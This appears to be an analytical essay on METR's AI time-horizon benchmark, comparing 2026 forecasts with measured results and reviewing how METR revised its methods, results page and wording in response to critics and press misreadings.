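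Cotra forecast on 14 January 2026 that the longest measured horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th percentile was 40.

By 5 March, Cotra considered that forecast much too low. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that take longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler from very exact specifications. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in ten months, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

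A horizon of about 40 hours in November is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and less than half of the March guess. Cotra was right in March that the January median of 24 hours was too low, but it was off by only about 0.7 of a doubling, while the March guess was too high by at least 1.3 doublings. So far the January forecast, which Cotra retracted, has been closer than the March guess, though a newer model could change this before the end of the year.

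The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the release of TH1.1, predicted an error in the other direction, with growth slowing in 2026 and returning fully to seven-month doublings in 2027. It argued that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their spending on computing, and that they could not increase it tenfold so easily once it became a large part. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no such slowdown yet, but the forecast for 2027 can't be tested until then.

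*AI 2027* assumed that growth would be faster than exponential, and so far its forecast has been too fast. Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons at 80 percent success are 111 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as those inside Google. The METR-style estimates that Naam matched to the same companies' models were 33 and 41 times as long as those internal horizons. The scenario's horizons are therefore about three times as long as the METR-style estimates, or roughly one and a half doublings ahead. This comparison doesn't depend on how well METR's tasks represent office work.

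### Was the shape wrong, or the speed?

METR's 2025 projection was mainly wrong about speed. Growth still looks exponential, but at nearly twice the rate METR projected. The time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is 5.3 doublings in about 19 months, or one every three and a half months. That is about the same as the doubling time of 109 days that METR found for the period since 2024 under TH1, and the 3.6 months in its November report.

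The mistake was to fit a single trend to the whole period since 2019, even though growth had sped up partway through. The several years of slow growth kept the average doubling time at about seven months despite the much shorter period of fast growth that followed. Kwa and colleagues had seen that o3 was above the trend line and wrote that growth might have sped up since 2024, but they had few recent models and used the longer trend for their main projection. Two exponential trends fit the record since 2019 better than one. *AI 2027* and similar forecasts depend on a doubling time that keeps getting shorter, and there has been no clear sign of that since the change.

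That could change if AI speeds up AI research, the most specific reason given for expecting faster growth. In November 2026, METR reported that AI abilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous year, measured by the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR considers AI's own contribution the main reason the faster pace has continued, but that the public version of the report leaves out most of the evidence. Cotra was not involved in the investigation.

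Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress requires making researchers about ten times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power and because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. As discoveries get harder, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the current pace. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on whether AI's help grows fast enough to outweigh this increasing difficulty, and a trend line fitted to past horizons contains no information about that.

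If horizons follow the index, a twofold speed-up should eventually cut the doubling time in METR's chart roughly in half. The public figure of 3.6 months doesn't show this. Anthropic is only one company, and the November chart covers only public models, so the speed-up may not have reached the chart yet. The index and the horizon may also no longer move together now that METR uses longer tasks.

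## Which criticisms changed what METR publishes?

Since March 2025, METR has changed both how it measures time horizons and the text it publishes with the measurements. It changed the method mainly because it found faults in its own work or because models had become too capable for the tasks. Critics and careless readers had more influence on the text, though METR seldom gives its reasons and rarely names a critic.

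### The chart at four dates

METR presented the chart in March 2025 in an announcement called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The announcement mentioned software in its text but not in its title, and METR later added "Software" to the paper's title. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had moderate uncertainty, with an interval of 28 to 94 minutes.

On 6 February 2026, METR opened its results page, where readers could choose between TH1.1, which METR labels as current, and the original TH1, which covers models up to November 2025. Two weeks later the page included Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval whose upper limit was more than twelve times its lower limit.

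By May, the page showed both 50 and 80 percent horizons and answered eleven common questions. Readers could pick a model and see every task as a point, coloured by how often the model succeeded, along with the fitted curve. The small number of long tasks is much easier to see in this view than in the main chart. The new warning about measurements above 16 hours appeared beside the chart. The page links to the analysis code and raw data, which have made most of the outside reanalyses possible. Readers can therefore check METR's calculations, but most of its tasks remain private.

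The page's dated change log is incomplete. Of its 17 entries up to 8 May 2026, 15 add models. It has no entry for 29 January, when METR released TH1.1 and revised 14 horizons. The 3 March entry is one sentence about correcting the regularization mistake, and it omits the size of the correction, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. METR explained the correction in a thread on X, which its progress report links to. The log also omits most wording changes. One answer mentions Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the page opened, so METR must have edited that answer without logging the change.

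The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 report is more guarded than the 2025 title. It covers only abilities relevant to AI research and development, and it adds that these "are getting harder to measure". The report also includes both the exponential trend and the judgment tasks, on which models do badly.

### Kwa's January 2026 note

METR's most direct reply to its critics is the note on limitations that Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in January 2026. METR lists it as a response to "some misinterpretations". Kwa wrote that the paper had attracted attention and criticism in nine months. He thought many people overstated how precise the measurements were and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

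Kwa says some complaints respond to claims METR never made, such as that an AI can work alone for the length of its horizon or that people can hand over every shorter task. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but Kwa, writing for METR, says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

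He accepts many other criticisms outright, including that METR's choice of tasks may be biased, that its suite was running out of tasks longer than two hours, and that there was too little data for some of the secondary analyses. He writes that the team did "the least work we could" to get a sufficiently robust result, because writing tasks and timing people were expensive.

Kwa also concedes that the SWAA tasks are lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. He argues that this hardly matters, because the slope of the trend is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. If the trend were drawn through only GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, the horizon would double every 164 days with the half-second figure and every 198 days with the three-second figure. Including the models between them reduces the difference,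 so Kwa is roughly right about the long-run trend, though the effect is not negligible.

He still defends using the time horizon to put benchmark results in human terms, and he defends the rate of improvement it gives across several orders of magnitude. He considers the most important numbers to be a doubling every six to seven months and a one-month horizon in 2030, and he thinks the paper did well on both.

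Yet Kwa begins the note by saying that horizons had grown about sixfold in those nine months, which is one doubling every three and a half months. At one doubling every seven months, they would have grown only about 2.4-fold. Nine months is a short period, and Kwa was defending a trend measured since 2019, but the sixfold growth was already a reason to doubt the 2030 projection. Results from later models have confirmed that doubt, and his concessions about precision have held up better than the forecast he defended.

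### Answering critics through questions and answers

The results page is much less candid in tone than Kwa's note. Kwa writes in the first person about doubts and shortcuts, while METR uses the page to answer set questions in a few sentences each, beginning three of the answers with "No". METR names no critics there, but several of the questions closely match critics' objections. One is whether an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs. METR answers that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

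This works well against simple misreadings but less well in disputes about method, where some of METR's answers are weaker than what its own staff had written elsewhere.

METR expects horizons at very high success rates to follow the same trend as the 50 and 80 percent horizons, because those two trends are so similar. Two weeks before the page opened, Kwa had warned that the two estimates are not fully independent and called the 80 percent figure something of an afterthought.

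The page also describes the human times too favourably. On it, METR says that it timed people on the majority of its tasks and relied on estimates for "some". That is accurate for the suite as a whole, but by the figures METR gave in January, it relied on estimates for 26 of the 31 longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

METR has also answered criticism about the shape of the trend. It says an S-shaped logistic curve, which would eventually level off, is a poor fit because growth shows no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling, but it also means the data can't rule one out, so METR is wrong to call the curve a poor fit. METR doesn't discuss the milder forms of acceleration that Moss tested.

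### Which models get a published horizon?

METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It gives priority to tests that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, but sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR tells readers not to treat its time horizon page as a complete record of the most capable models.

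Each measurement usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR first adjusts the scaffold on a small development set of tasks, then makes about 1,000 runs on a separate test set. The runs should in theory take a day, but the software breaks or tasks need fixing. For models with open weights, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since most of the tasks are private.

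That workload can explain a late figure or a skipped model, but it hardly explains the long gap in 2026. METR added eight models to the page between early February and 8 May, then seems to have added none until the November report, 196 days later. The longest gap between earlier entries was 72 days. METR was still testing new models during the 2026 gap, as its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 shows. Saturation is more likely to be the main cause, although METR gave no separate reasons for the models it left out.

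In a period like this, the policy leaves readers unable to tell whether a model is missing because METR was busy or because the model was too capable for the suite. Others filled the gap with their own estimates, including the conversions from benchmark scores that Naam criticises. Those conversions produced METR-style horizons for September that METR had never measured.

### What changed for each criticism

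The table sets out METR's response to each of the main criticisms. Where it describes methods, it refers to TH1.1 unless it mentions TH2.

| Criticism | What METR said | Changes to the measurement | Changes to wording or display | What METR left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the tasks are software | Horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude | None to the main suite; a separate study of other fields in 2025 | "Software" in the paper's title; an answer on the results page | The main suite's focus on software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
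| The tasks are tidy and a program scores them | Real work is messier, and agents do worse on it | Separate judgment tasks in November 2026 | An answer about automating jobs | Automatic scoring for the time horizon |
| The human times are unreliable | They are probably too long for people who know the project | Revised times for 26 tasks | Advice to think of a new hire or freelancer | Leaving out failed attempts; the geometric mean |
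| A 50 percent success rate is too low | Some work needs 98 percent or more | None | An 80 percent view; an answer about 99 percent | 50 percent as the main figure |
| The fitted curve is questionable | Other reasonable curves give somewhat different horizons | Removal of the regularization mistake | A one-line entry in the change log | A separate slope for each agent |
| There are too few long tasks | The suite was nearly saturated | 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1; longer ones in TH2 | The 16-hour warning | Estimated times for most of the long tasks |
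| The trend may not continue | Horizons of months or years are hard to interpret | Added trends starting in 2023 and 2024 | Kwa's warning about long projections | The exponential trend line |

The January note is the only item in this record that METR attributes directly to outsiders. METR says it changed the tasks in TH1.1 because of faults in them and because it needed more long ones, and that it later needed still longer tasks because of saturation. In December 2025, a critic had complained about the shortage of long tasks, but METR doesn't say that this influenced its plans.

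The cause of several changes is undocumented. METR hasn't said why it changed the paper's title or who first noticed the regularization mistake. MIT Technology Review published an article about misunderstandings of the chart on 5 February 2026, the day before the results page opened, but METR is unlikely to have built the page in a day. The November report's appendix of diagnostics came after Nguyen and Fithian published their advice on 8 October, but METR may have planned the appendix long before.

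Other requests would have changed the chart's message more. Witkin wanted METR to lead with the messier tasks, and argued that the work would then have had much less impact. METR mentions the effect of messiness in an answer below the chart, which helps careful readers but is far from what Witkin asked for. ErnestScribbler's request for data on who attempted which task would be easier to meet. It dates from 29 November, so it is too early to conclude anything from the lack of a reply.

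METR has also accepted one criticism without yet fully acting on it. In the TH1.1 announcement, it wrote that updating the suite had highlighted how important it is to define the range of tasks it wants to measure. But it referred readers to principles scattered across the original paper, its guidance for people who submit tasks, and the study of other fields. Without a single definition, nobody can tell whether a new task makes the suite more representative.

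### Did the caveats reach the public?

The original paper doesn't claim that its findings apply to tasks in general, as Gary Marcus acknowledges in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He objects to social media posts that did make that claim. He says none of the tweets he saw mentioned that a graph about software might not hold for other kinds of cognition.

METR's staff later also tried to correct this through the press. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review for its February article that people were "reading too much into the graph". In its progress report, METR recommended the article as "particularly nuanced". The journalist Derek Thompson quoted Von Arx in his guide to misunderstandings of the chart, but only paying subscribers could read the full analysis.

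Three weeks after the MIT Technology Review article, the British radio station Coast FM carried a news story about the chart, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). The story explained that METR assesses software development, then reported that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. Seven months was METR's own long-run figure for how quickly the length of the tasks doubles, so "twice as good" was an error. With a slope of 0.87, an agent that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks would succeed at about 65 percent of them after its horizon doubled.

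MIT Technology Review returned to the subject in November, and Newsroom America's summary of that article shows how the plot gets misread. The summary repeats the warning about misreadings, but says the original plot showed the length of tasks that models could "successfully complete" doubling every four months, without mentioning the 50 percent success rate. METR had found that doubling time only for more recent models, and its March 2025 announcement gave seven months for the original plot. The article may have included the details missing from the summary.

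These few news stories show how the caveats get left out, but not what most people believe about the chart, which no source here measured. METR explains the success rate, the kind of task and the kind of worker in answers below the chart, and a journalist summarizing it in one sentence, or someone posting a screenshot, leaves them out. The 16-hour warning is more likely to be kept because METR put it next to the data. METR could also put "software tasks, 50 percent success, newcomer's hours" there.
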